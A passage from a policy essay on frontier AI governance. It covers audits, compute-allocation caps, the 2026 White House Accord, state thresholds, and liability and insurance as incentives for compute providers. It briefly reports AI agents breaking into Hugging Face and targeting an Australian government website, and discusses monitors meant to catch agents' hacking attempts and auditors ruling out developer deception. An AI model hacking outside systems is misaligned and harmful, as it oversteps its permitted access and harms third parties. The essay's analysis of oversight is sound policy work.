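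Congress would probably have to act as well. According to Heim and colleagues, the emergency powers behind the 2023 rules cover only foreign customers, and the law that lets the government demand information from American companies does not set up ongoing verification.

### Auditing against someone else's standard

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal of this kind for testing providers. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though authorship does not commit those organisations to the proposal. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

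An auditor mainly provides confidence to outsiders, who cannot inspect a developer's confidential evidence. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust a company that assesses itself. The same suspicion would apply to an auditor that had written the standard, because it would be judging its own work as well as the developer's. When someone else writes the standard, a reader can reject it and still believe the auditor's finding. For example, someone who thinks OpenAI's definition of Critical is too lax might still want to know whether OpenAI followed it.

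Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

1. At the first level, which is the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can speak mainly about a particular system.
2. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
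3. At the third, the auditor takes still less on trust. This is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
4. At the fourth, also out of reach for now, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors need more access at higher levels and for broader audits. This access can include a model's internals, the training process, records of the company's compute use and decisions, and interviews with staff.

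Suppose OpenAI claims that it paused its largest training run. A first-level auditor might read the company's account of the pause and ask questions about it. A second-level auditor might also interview the engineers and look at the logs. An auditor would need something close to the fourth level to rule out a secret run on machines missing from the logs. METR's position inside Anthropic gives it much of the necessary access, but six people cannot easily prove that no hidden data centre exists.

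Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, which may take only days or weeks for a fast-changing system.

### Auditing how developers use compute

A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, shows where an audit ends and an objective begins. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to spend less of their computing power on capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable. The developer would first have to show how it uses its compute:

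1. It logs every job, with the type of chip, the hours and the purpose.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with the figures below, which do not describe any actual company.

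| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. An auditor can check whether a company is at 66% without judging whether that is too high. The safety objective is the limit that brings the capabilities share down.

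The group has suggested several limits that the same audit could check. The illustration uses 20%. In the version they posted on their blog a day later, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a 15% cap. They think that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare stronger policies. Their colleague Lifland (2026) mentions a 10% cap as an example in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

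Lifland distinguishes the restriction a policy imposes from what someone must verify to enforce it. Some policies would apply a cap at all times, others only after a trigger. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers a trigger. It would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage companies to shift resources only if they cross one. A compute audit would help under either kind of policy.

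The auditor has to establish that the logged jobs are what the developer says they are, and that no compute is missing from the log. Cloud companies could help find missing compute by sharing their bills. If a developer's log lists 400,000 chips but cloud companies billed it for 500,000, the auditor can ask about the other 100,000. Bills would not reveal chips that the developer owns.

Dean and Larsen say the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error within about 6% even during a slowdown. That figure is a forecast for a system nobody has built, and in the blog version they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

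### Where measuring becomes deciding

Even an auditor who only measures has to make choices, and some of them can change the objective in practice.

The auditor has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that the category is hard to define crisply. A developer whose capabilities research is capped at 15% of its compute might use 12% for plain capabilities research and another 5% to train models to follow instructions more faithfully, which makes them both safer and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the developer's total is 17%, which breaks the cap. If the auditor sorted jobs by their main purpose, the developer could classify the 5% as safety work and comply.

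Uncertainty in the estimates gives the auditor a similar power. If the 6% error means six percentage points of a company's total compute, an auditor who applies the 15% cap by passing every company with an estimate of 15% or lower could pass one that is really using 21%. An auditor who passes only companies that are certain to be within the cap must require an estimate of 9% or lower. The auditor's treatment of error would matter more than whether the legislature set the cap at 15% or 12%.

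Similarly, whoever picks the sample size for an audit decides how much cheating a company can expect to get away with. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that a company has labelled as non-capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose 5% of the compute under that label is really capabilities work, and reviewers always recognise it. A sample of 30 would then include at least one mislabelled project about 79% of the time. If only 1% is mislabelled, the figure falls to 26%.

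The biggest choice is the metric. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He hopes this will help the industry agree on how to pace development. thezvi welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but objects that perplexity captures only the first stage of training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of it.

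A compute cap has the opposite weakness, because a company could stay under it and still advance quickly if its researchers kept finding better methods. An employee of METR, speaking personally, thought perplexity was "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Choosing between the two metrics therefore partly means choosing which kind of progress to restrain, and it would be odd to leave that choice to an auditor as a technical detail.

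Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria so that the developer cannot control the result. This gives the auditors some influence over the objective, even though others set the standards.

### Published criteria and appeals

Defenders of the separation can reply that the auditor need not make these choices alone. Before any audit began, a regulator could consult testers and then publish the definition of capabilities research, the smallest acceptable sample and how error should be treated. The auditor would then apply a rule that the public could read and criticise. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee auditors, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government.

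Appeals would settle some of the questions that the published rules leave open. A developer that thought the auditor had misclassified a project could take the dispute to someone else, and the decision would guide later audits. Heim and colleagues include an appeals process in their plan for cloud companies, and Brundage and colleagues would give developers a structured way to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. But developers' appeals would not correct an auditor who is too lenient. The public would need some way to challenge a pass, but would rarely see enough of the evidence to do so.

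This reply works well for choices that somebody can foresee and write down, such as the sample size. It works less well for new kinds of research that fit none of the published categories, which AI companies often produce. Publishing the rules also helps anyone who wants to game them. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from gaming, which limits how much a regulator can reveal. A regulator might publish the definition and the sample size but let the auditor draw the 30 projects only after the two weeks had ended.

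Appeals also take time. If a panel needed six weeks to rule on a disputed project, the developer would publish about three more disclosures before it got an answer. The rules would have to specify whether the project counted towards the cap in the meantime. If it did not count, a developer could run capabilities research for six weeks by calling it safety work and appealing.

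## Leaving the objectives to developers or to public authorities

If testers only check and cloud companies only enforce, somebody else has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The main candidates are developers and public authorities, such as legislatures and regulators. People who favour developers argue that suppliers such as testers and cloud companies know too little about a model to decide what should stop it. People who favour public authorities argue that neither suppliers nor developers have the right to decide how much danger the public faces.

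### What developers can offer

A developer has its models' training records, the results of its internal tests, and staff who use the models before anyone else. It can also change a threshold within days, whereas a legislature may need years.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to finish. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 11 steps and completed none of its 15 attempts. Five months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six out of ten. A legislator who drafted a bill in November on the assumption that no model could complete such an attack would have had to redraft it in the spring.

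Developers are also at least partly accountable for the results. California's attorney general and the non-profit LASST each sued OpenAI, rather than the companies that rent it computing power, over the Hugging Face breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its flotation prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to choose its thresholds carefully. But the strength of that incentive depends on the law, and Duball notes that developers' liability is hard to assess without concrete rules.

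### The White House Accord

The US government endorsed leaving objectives with developers on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each company commits to four things:

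1. It will set up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. It will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
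4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

None of the four commitments includes a risk threshold, so the company decides what its controls are intended to achieve. Suppose it designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to hack outsiders. An auditor who finds that the monitor catches 52% could truthfully report that it is operating as intended.

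The company also chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common way to test. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that turning the commitments into law later may make sense.

One signatory, Jensen Huang, runs Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Signing gives Nvidia no power over its customers, because each company's commitments concern its own technology. However, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, so Nvidia has a place in those discussions. METR and the other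 outside testers did not sign and were not promised a place.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support. It welcomed letting companies pick an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also thought the promises might have some force, because the companies made them publicly and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke them. Enforcement would work best against a company that never held the audit it promised. It would be much less useful against a company with a lax threshold, because no signatory promised a strict one.

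Cato's reservations were mostly about what the accord leaves out. It doesn't specify who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions the government may impose, or what happens if a new developer never signs. Smaller companies had no part in the negotiations, although the accord may shape the rules that eventually apply to them.

### The argument from a democratic mandate

Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to release it. They might both accept that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that closes a country's hospitals for a week, and that it will speed up the search for new drugs, but only one of them thinks the risk is worth taking. Further testing might change the estimate, but it cannot determine how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

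Patients in those hospitals can't each negotiate with the developer. Democracies usually leave such questions to elected governments, or to regulators who answer to them, as with drink-driving limits and nuclear safety. Developers and cloud companies answer to their customers and shareholders, and have no authority from the people they might put at risk.

OpenAI accepts much of this argument. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, its June 2026 proposal for American law, says that such choices "should be made through democratic processes" with a sound understanding of what frontier models can do. However, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still gives the decision to the company's leadership.

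A defender of the accord could reply that Trump was elected too, and that he chose to leave the objectives with companies. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a democratic decision must produce strict rules. But the accord was not a law debated by a legislature, and voters seem to want stricter rules. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

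A public authority can also lose much of its advantage by working in secret, because voters can hardly hold officials to account for rules they cannot read. In August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules were unpublished and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. The following month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews of frontier models.

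The mandate also stops at the border, and one of the systems that OpenAI's agents targeted in 2026 was an Australian government website.

### Publishing a threshold and setting one

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to have thresholds but leave them to choose the level.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the law penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. A company could publish a lax threshold, stay within it, and face no penalty. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

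Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under state law but fall well short of the thousands of deaths that OpenAI calls "severe". The states have set one part of a safety objective, the severity of the harm to prevent, but not what likelihood of that harm is too high or what finding must stop a release.

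The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This public threshold determines which models the duties cover, but not what a developer must do if a test goes badly. Under the Act's code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

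In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised lawmakers to base coverage thresholds on what they want a policy to achieve, and to make sure they can later replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

Governments can sometimes stop a model without having published a threshold. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, overnight. Exame's *Chefes da OpenAI, Anthropic e DeepMind pedem regulação urgente da IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than two weeks negotiating their release, with no set procedure. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved. The government had exercised something close to a hold right, but neither company had a published standard to consult.

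### Three executives' plans

The freeze helped persuade developers that they needed clearer rules. Within five weeks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single US-led body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

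Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would pay for it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him as proposing that companies share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

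In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that he preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. Congress would give it the power to block an unsafe model from the start. Sam Altman of OpenAI later proposed a US-led international forum to set safety standards that countries everywhere would accept. Exame compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to models and markets as the reward for complying.

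Amodei's plan best fits the argument from a democratic mandate, because a legislature would give the agency its power. How well Hassabis's plan fits depends more on the board, whose independent majority could outvote the developers but would not necessarily be accountable to voters. A cloud company might get one of the industry seats, which would give a compute provider a vote, but industry would hold a minority of the seats. Altman's forum would do most for people outside the United States, though it would probably take the longest to reach agreement.

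OpenAI then said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create their own standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight of the body, but according to later reports, they planned to start without it (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

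Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, citing The Information, says the White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before it got involved. The watchdog would set testing standards and auditor qualifications, and define how developers' voluntary commitments work in practice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was reportedly among those being considered as scientific advisers. Advice from a tester would be welcome, but under this plan the companies being audited would help decide who may audit them.

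### One threshold for every developer

A shared authority would need thresholds that apply to every company, but developers' current thresholds are hard to combine. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's Critical level for hacking had no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had dropped its separate threshold for hacking. The researchers propose common minimum thresholds, with any company free to set stricter ones.

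They start by estimating the expected harm from each type of attack, multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $50 million a year.

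The harm also depends on who can use the model, so the researchers adjust the total for how the developer releases it. Their central estimates imply that a model able to complete a whole attack would add roughly $67 billion of damage a year if anyone could use it through an ordinary public service. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be through such a service. The researchers stress that they chose many of the inputs themselves and that the figures are illustrative.

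Their lowest proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model could complete the 32-step attack at all, under these conditions:

- The model gets a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. Models do better with more, so a test with a smaller budget could miss a dangerous one.
- The testers fix the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance.
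- The lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate must be above zero.

No model released before 2026 had finished the attack. GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times, so both would have crossed the threshold.

The third condition fails to stop one lucky success from triggering the rule, which is its purpose. The researchers specify a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten attempts, a 95% interval starts at about 0.25%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so whoever chose the number of attempts would be setting part of the objective.

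Requiring a lower end of 2% instead of zero is one way to fix this. Even without that change, an outside tester could apply the threshold to any company's model and compare the results. Nobody could yet enforce it, because no public body has the power to make every developer take the test and to penalise those that ignore the result. The researchers also could not set a threshold for biological weapons, because they found too little evidence to justify one.

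### Judging one's own case

Developers profit from the releases their thresholds might stop, which is the most obvious objection to letting them set the objectives. Of twelve company safety policies METR compared in 2025, only eight included conditions for halting development. Competition makes the problem worse because when one company adopts a weak threshold, its rivals come under pressure to match it, even if their own staff would prefer a stricter one.

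A developer's knowledge also helps only if the people in charge use it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Supporters of self-regulation have some good replies. In NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with the latitude that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing" and wanted assurance that developers' intentions match the public's interests. The accord's auditors and board committees might catch a company that ignored its own rules, but they would not help much if those rules were too weak.

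A common minimum would deal with that problem while preserving much of what developers do well. It would only stop them from going below the minimum, so they could still discover new dangers, respond within days and adopt stricter thresholds of their own.

### Whether governments can keep up

Governments have their own weaknesses. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI. Some members of the group planning the developers' standards authority thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

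OpenAI's blueprint notes that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and experts in cyber, biological and nuclear defence that no company can match. The government may know less than OpenAI about how a model works but more about what a hostile state would do with it, and setting a threshold for hacking capabilities requires both kinds of knowledge.

Public authorities could also separate the parts of an objective that change slowly from those that change quickly. A legislature could decide how much harm is catastrophic and what likelihood of it is tolerable. A regulator could then choose the test, consulting testers and developers, and replace it when models become too capable for it. A test that uses a simulated network might need replacing after a year, even if the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe stays the same for decades.

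Speed also carries a risk, because a developer that can tighten a threshold in a week can loosen it just as quickly, perhaps just before a release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that the United States could lose its lead if a model is delayed "even by a month", about as long as the review Hassabis proposed. If he is right, a public review has a real drawback. But whether to accept that drawback is another question about acceptable risk, and Meta has a commercial interest in the answer.

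### Who shapes the public rules

A public authority may adopt rules that the largest developers wrote. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let companies "form a safety cartel". He believes that many of the companies' concerns are genuine, but also that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious" because Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price.

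Even well-meant rules can favour large companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $50 million. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which helps, but a small company that built a frontier model would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

Some smaller competitors have objected to the leading companies' calls for regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example a post by the Canadian company Cohere headed "Who gets to define the rules for AI". The same question applies to the accord, because only six companies signed it and they will meet to develop the standards.

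The large companies do not all want the same rules, which makes a simple cartel less likely. Pielemeier and colleagues compared five companies' proposals in November 2026:

| Company | Public body | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Could block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | Developers would certify their own models before a major release |
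| OpenAI | A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not addressed |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator | Would license models for deployment and data centres for training |
| Meta | No body to review releases | Rejects review before release |

These differences give a legislature some choice and make it easier to spot a proposal that mainly suits its sponsor. Google's proposal is milder than the plan from the head of its own AI laboratory, who wanted to require frontier models to pass an outside test. Anthropic proposes assigning assessors at random, but the accord it signed lets each company choose its own.

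Microsoft's proposal is the most relevant to compute providers because it came from one of the largest cloud companies and would have given suppliers like Microsoft public duties. The regulator would have licensed data centres, and cloud companies would have had to know who their customers were. Microsoft did not ask for a say in setting its customers' thresholds.

Formal seats for compute providers could even increase the incumbents' influence over public rules. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX could each be represented both as a developer and as a provider. Cohere would still be represented at most once, and the hospital's patients would not be represented at all unless a public authority spoke for them.

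## Whether bearing risk aligns a provider with the public interest

A cloud company would have its own reason to refuse to run an AI model that might help someone attack a hospital if the attack would cost the company enough money. The refusal would benefit the hospital's patients, even though the company does not represent them. This argument is more practical than the claim that anyone who bears a risk deserves a say in it. It treats a provider's exposure to losses as a reason to trust its judgement, and it works only if those losses rise and fall with everyone else's.

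### How a company discounts a large harm

Economists call a harm external when it falls on people other than those who chose to run the risk. A company may save money by letting its factory pollute a river, while fishermen downstream lose their living. If a court makes the company compensate them, it has to count their losses alongside its own.

That remedy fails when the damages are more than the factory can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how such a "judgment-proof" firm would behave. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

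Shavell's model shows how far precautions fall short. Let *x* be the dollar value of the effort (not cash) a firm puts into care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the firm chooses the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)L*. But a firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and which cares only about its average result, minimises *x + p(x)y*, so it takes only as much care as if the accident could do *y* of harm. If *L* is $50 billion and *y* is $1 billion, a precaution that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth $500 million to society and $10 million to the firm.

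These formulas assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. A court would still have to decide what proper care means for a frontier training run.

There is good evidence that the problem is real. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance against damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

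Some compute providers are rich enough to take large liabilities seriously. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which run three of the largest clouds, each had assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A testing firm of Irregular's size could not pay nearly that much in damages. Even the largest cloud companies might be unable to pay for the harms that OpenAI calls "severe".

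A provider can also ignore a harm, however much it could afford to pay, if only the developer will be held liable. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach, for example, named no cloud company.

### One provider and two training runs

Suppose a cloud company has $1 billion in assets and earns $20 million for hosting a training run. It decides whether to host a run based on its expected profit, and a court would hold it liable for all the harm the run caused, up to the value of its assets.

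| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | $300m | $2bn |
| Possible harm | 1% chance of $50bn | 3% chance of $1bn |
| Expected harm | $500m | $30m |
| **Society's expected result** | **−$200m** | **+$1.97bn** |
| Provider's fee | $20m | $20m |
| Provider's expected loss | $10m | $30m |
| **Provider's expected result** | **+$10m** | **−$10m** |

Society should refuse run A and welcome run B, but the provider does the opposite. In run A, it has a 1% chance of losing its $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million, which the fee more than covers. It ignores the other $49 billion of harm. In run B, it would have to pay for all the harm and get almost none of the benefit, so it refuses.

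An indemnity can remove the provider's reason to refuse run B. If a solvent developer promises to cover the provider's losses, the provider expects to earn $20 million and lose nothing. A promise to cover half would be enough, because the provider's expected loss would fall to $15 million, less than the $20 million it earns. But a full indemnity would also double the provider's expected profit from run A, from $10 million to $20 million, and the provider would still have no reason to take the $49 billion into account.

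A richer provider, with more than $2 billion in assets, would rightly refuse run A because it would expect to lose more than its fee. But it would still refuse run B, along with any other run whose expected harm exceeded the fee, however much good the run might do. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about companies that sell legal help from AI, similarly warns that liability on its own can make companies too cautious about a new and uncertain technology. A higher fee has the opposite effect, and for $40 million the original provider would host both runs.

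Compulsory insurance separates the two runs better. If the law required the provider to carry $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $200 million for run A and $30 million for run B. The fee would not cover either premium, so the developer would have to pay more. A developer that expected to capture even a twentieth of run B's benefit, or $100 million, could easily afford to. Run A's premium would be two-thirds of the run's entire benefit to society, so few developers would think it worth paying.

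Insurance can also make people careless. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that an insurance requirement tends to improve precautions if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them if insurers cannot. Similarly, a testing firm whose client indemnifies it against every loss has less reason to check that its test network is offline, unless the client can check too.

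Real executives may fear bankruptcy far more than its weight in an average, and most would hate to have helped cause a catastrophe. Either motive might lead them to refuse run A. But a decent executive would want to avoid helping cause a catastrophe even if the company had nothing to lose, so that motive is no reason to give special authority to companies that bear risk.

### Card networks and stolen data

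Payment-card networks such as Visa and Mastercard write security rules for businesses they do not own, much as a cloud company might for a developer. Their shared standard, PCI DSS, sets out how shops and payment processors must protect card data. The industry developed it without a government requiring it to.

When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the cost, because they have to deal with the fraud and replace the cards. The networks shift some of that cost back to the shop. In cases that lawyers at BakerHostetler (2015) handled in 2014, fines for breaking the standard ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and the shop's liability to the banks ranged from $3 to $25 for each card at risk. At those rates, a retailer that exposed ten million cards could owe the banks between $30 million and $250 million, far more than the fine.

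The networks later used the same approach to get chips into American cards. Cooper and Zywicki, in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud*, describe a "liability shift" that made shops and banks responsible for fraud losses if they had not adopted the new technology. American card companies moved rapidly to replace the magnetic stripe, although no law required it.

It is harder to say how well the security standard worked. While it was in force, thieves got into the systems of several large retailers, including Target and Home Depot. *Controlling Security Risk and Fraud in Payment Systems* (2014), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, says that everyone involved in payments has considerable incentive to prevent fraud, but treats the constant reports of breaches and scams as a sign of weak security. The standard did not stop some very large thefts, but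 the breaches do not show how many more there would have been without it.

The networks' charges also leave out some of the people harmed. The per-card payment goes to banks, so a shopper who spends an afternoon on the phone sorting out her account gets nothing from it. In February 2014, after the Target breach, US Attorney General Eric Holder urged Congress to pass a national law on notifying people of data breaches. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* records that the Federal Trade Commission wanted a data security law as well, so neither was content to leave the matter to the companies that bore the fraud losses.

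Card fraud is unusually well suited to private rules because it happens every day, banks can count it in dollars, and a large retailer can usually pay for it. A cloud company that tried to charge a developer for each unit of catastrophic risk would have none of these advantages.

### Fire insurers and product standards

Fire insurers pay for burnt buildings, so they have a direct interest in safer wiring. The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago displayed 100,000 Edison light bulbs, but fires kept breaking out and worried the city's fire insurance authorities, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who worked on the problem, later founded a testing laboratory. Scientific American's *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, an article sponsored by the laboratory's successor, says that insurance underwriters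 and equipment manufacturers both paid for his early experiments.

Merrill's laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. In its own history, *129 Years*, UL dates its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, to 1903 and counts more than 1,700 standards since.

Exposure to one loss can lead an insurer to reduce others if the same precaution prevents them all. The insurers' interest in preventing fires helped other people in this way, even when nobody counted those people's losses. A fire in an insured warehouse might also kill the night watchman and spread to the house next door. The warehouse's insurer might owe nothing for either, but a fire door that reduced its losses would also protect the watchman and the house.

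UL still had to decide how much safety was worth paying for. One of its officials, quoted by the free-market publication Mises Daily, said it would be easy to write an overly strict standard, but then nobody could afford the product. The laboratory once built a fireproof office with ceramic tiles on the walls and ceiling, and it was expensive and unattractive. Weighing fire deaths against the price of a space heater requires a judgement about acceptable risk, and an insurer's bills are a poor guide to it because they don't include everything a family loses in a fire. By the late 1990s, UL was funded by testing and service fees from its clients, so its income no longer depended directly on those who paid for fire losses.

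UL's standards became widely used. In 1998, more than 14 billion new products carried its mark, and 80% of its standards were also approved American National Standards. But wide use does not show how many fires the standards prevented, because building codes, fire brigades and wiring also changed over the same century.

Private standards can also conflict with one another. More than five nationally recognised electrical standards existed by the end of the nineteenth century, and a history by PASS National describes their spread as a nightmare for manufacturers, electricians, insurers and consumers. A developer that rented from four cloud providers, each with its own risk threshold, might face similar problems.

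Insurers' wider record as private regulators is disputed. Trout cites cases in which they enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes. They have also missed some risks entirely. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They had a strong financial motive to anticipate such a loss, but a motive to look for risks does not guarantee finding them. Irregular also had a motive to look carefully, because its reputation was at stake in its tests, but it missed the real company's domain.

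### Nuclear operators and shared losses

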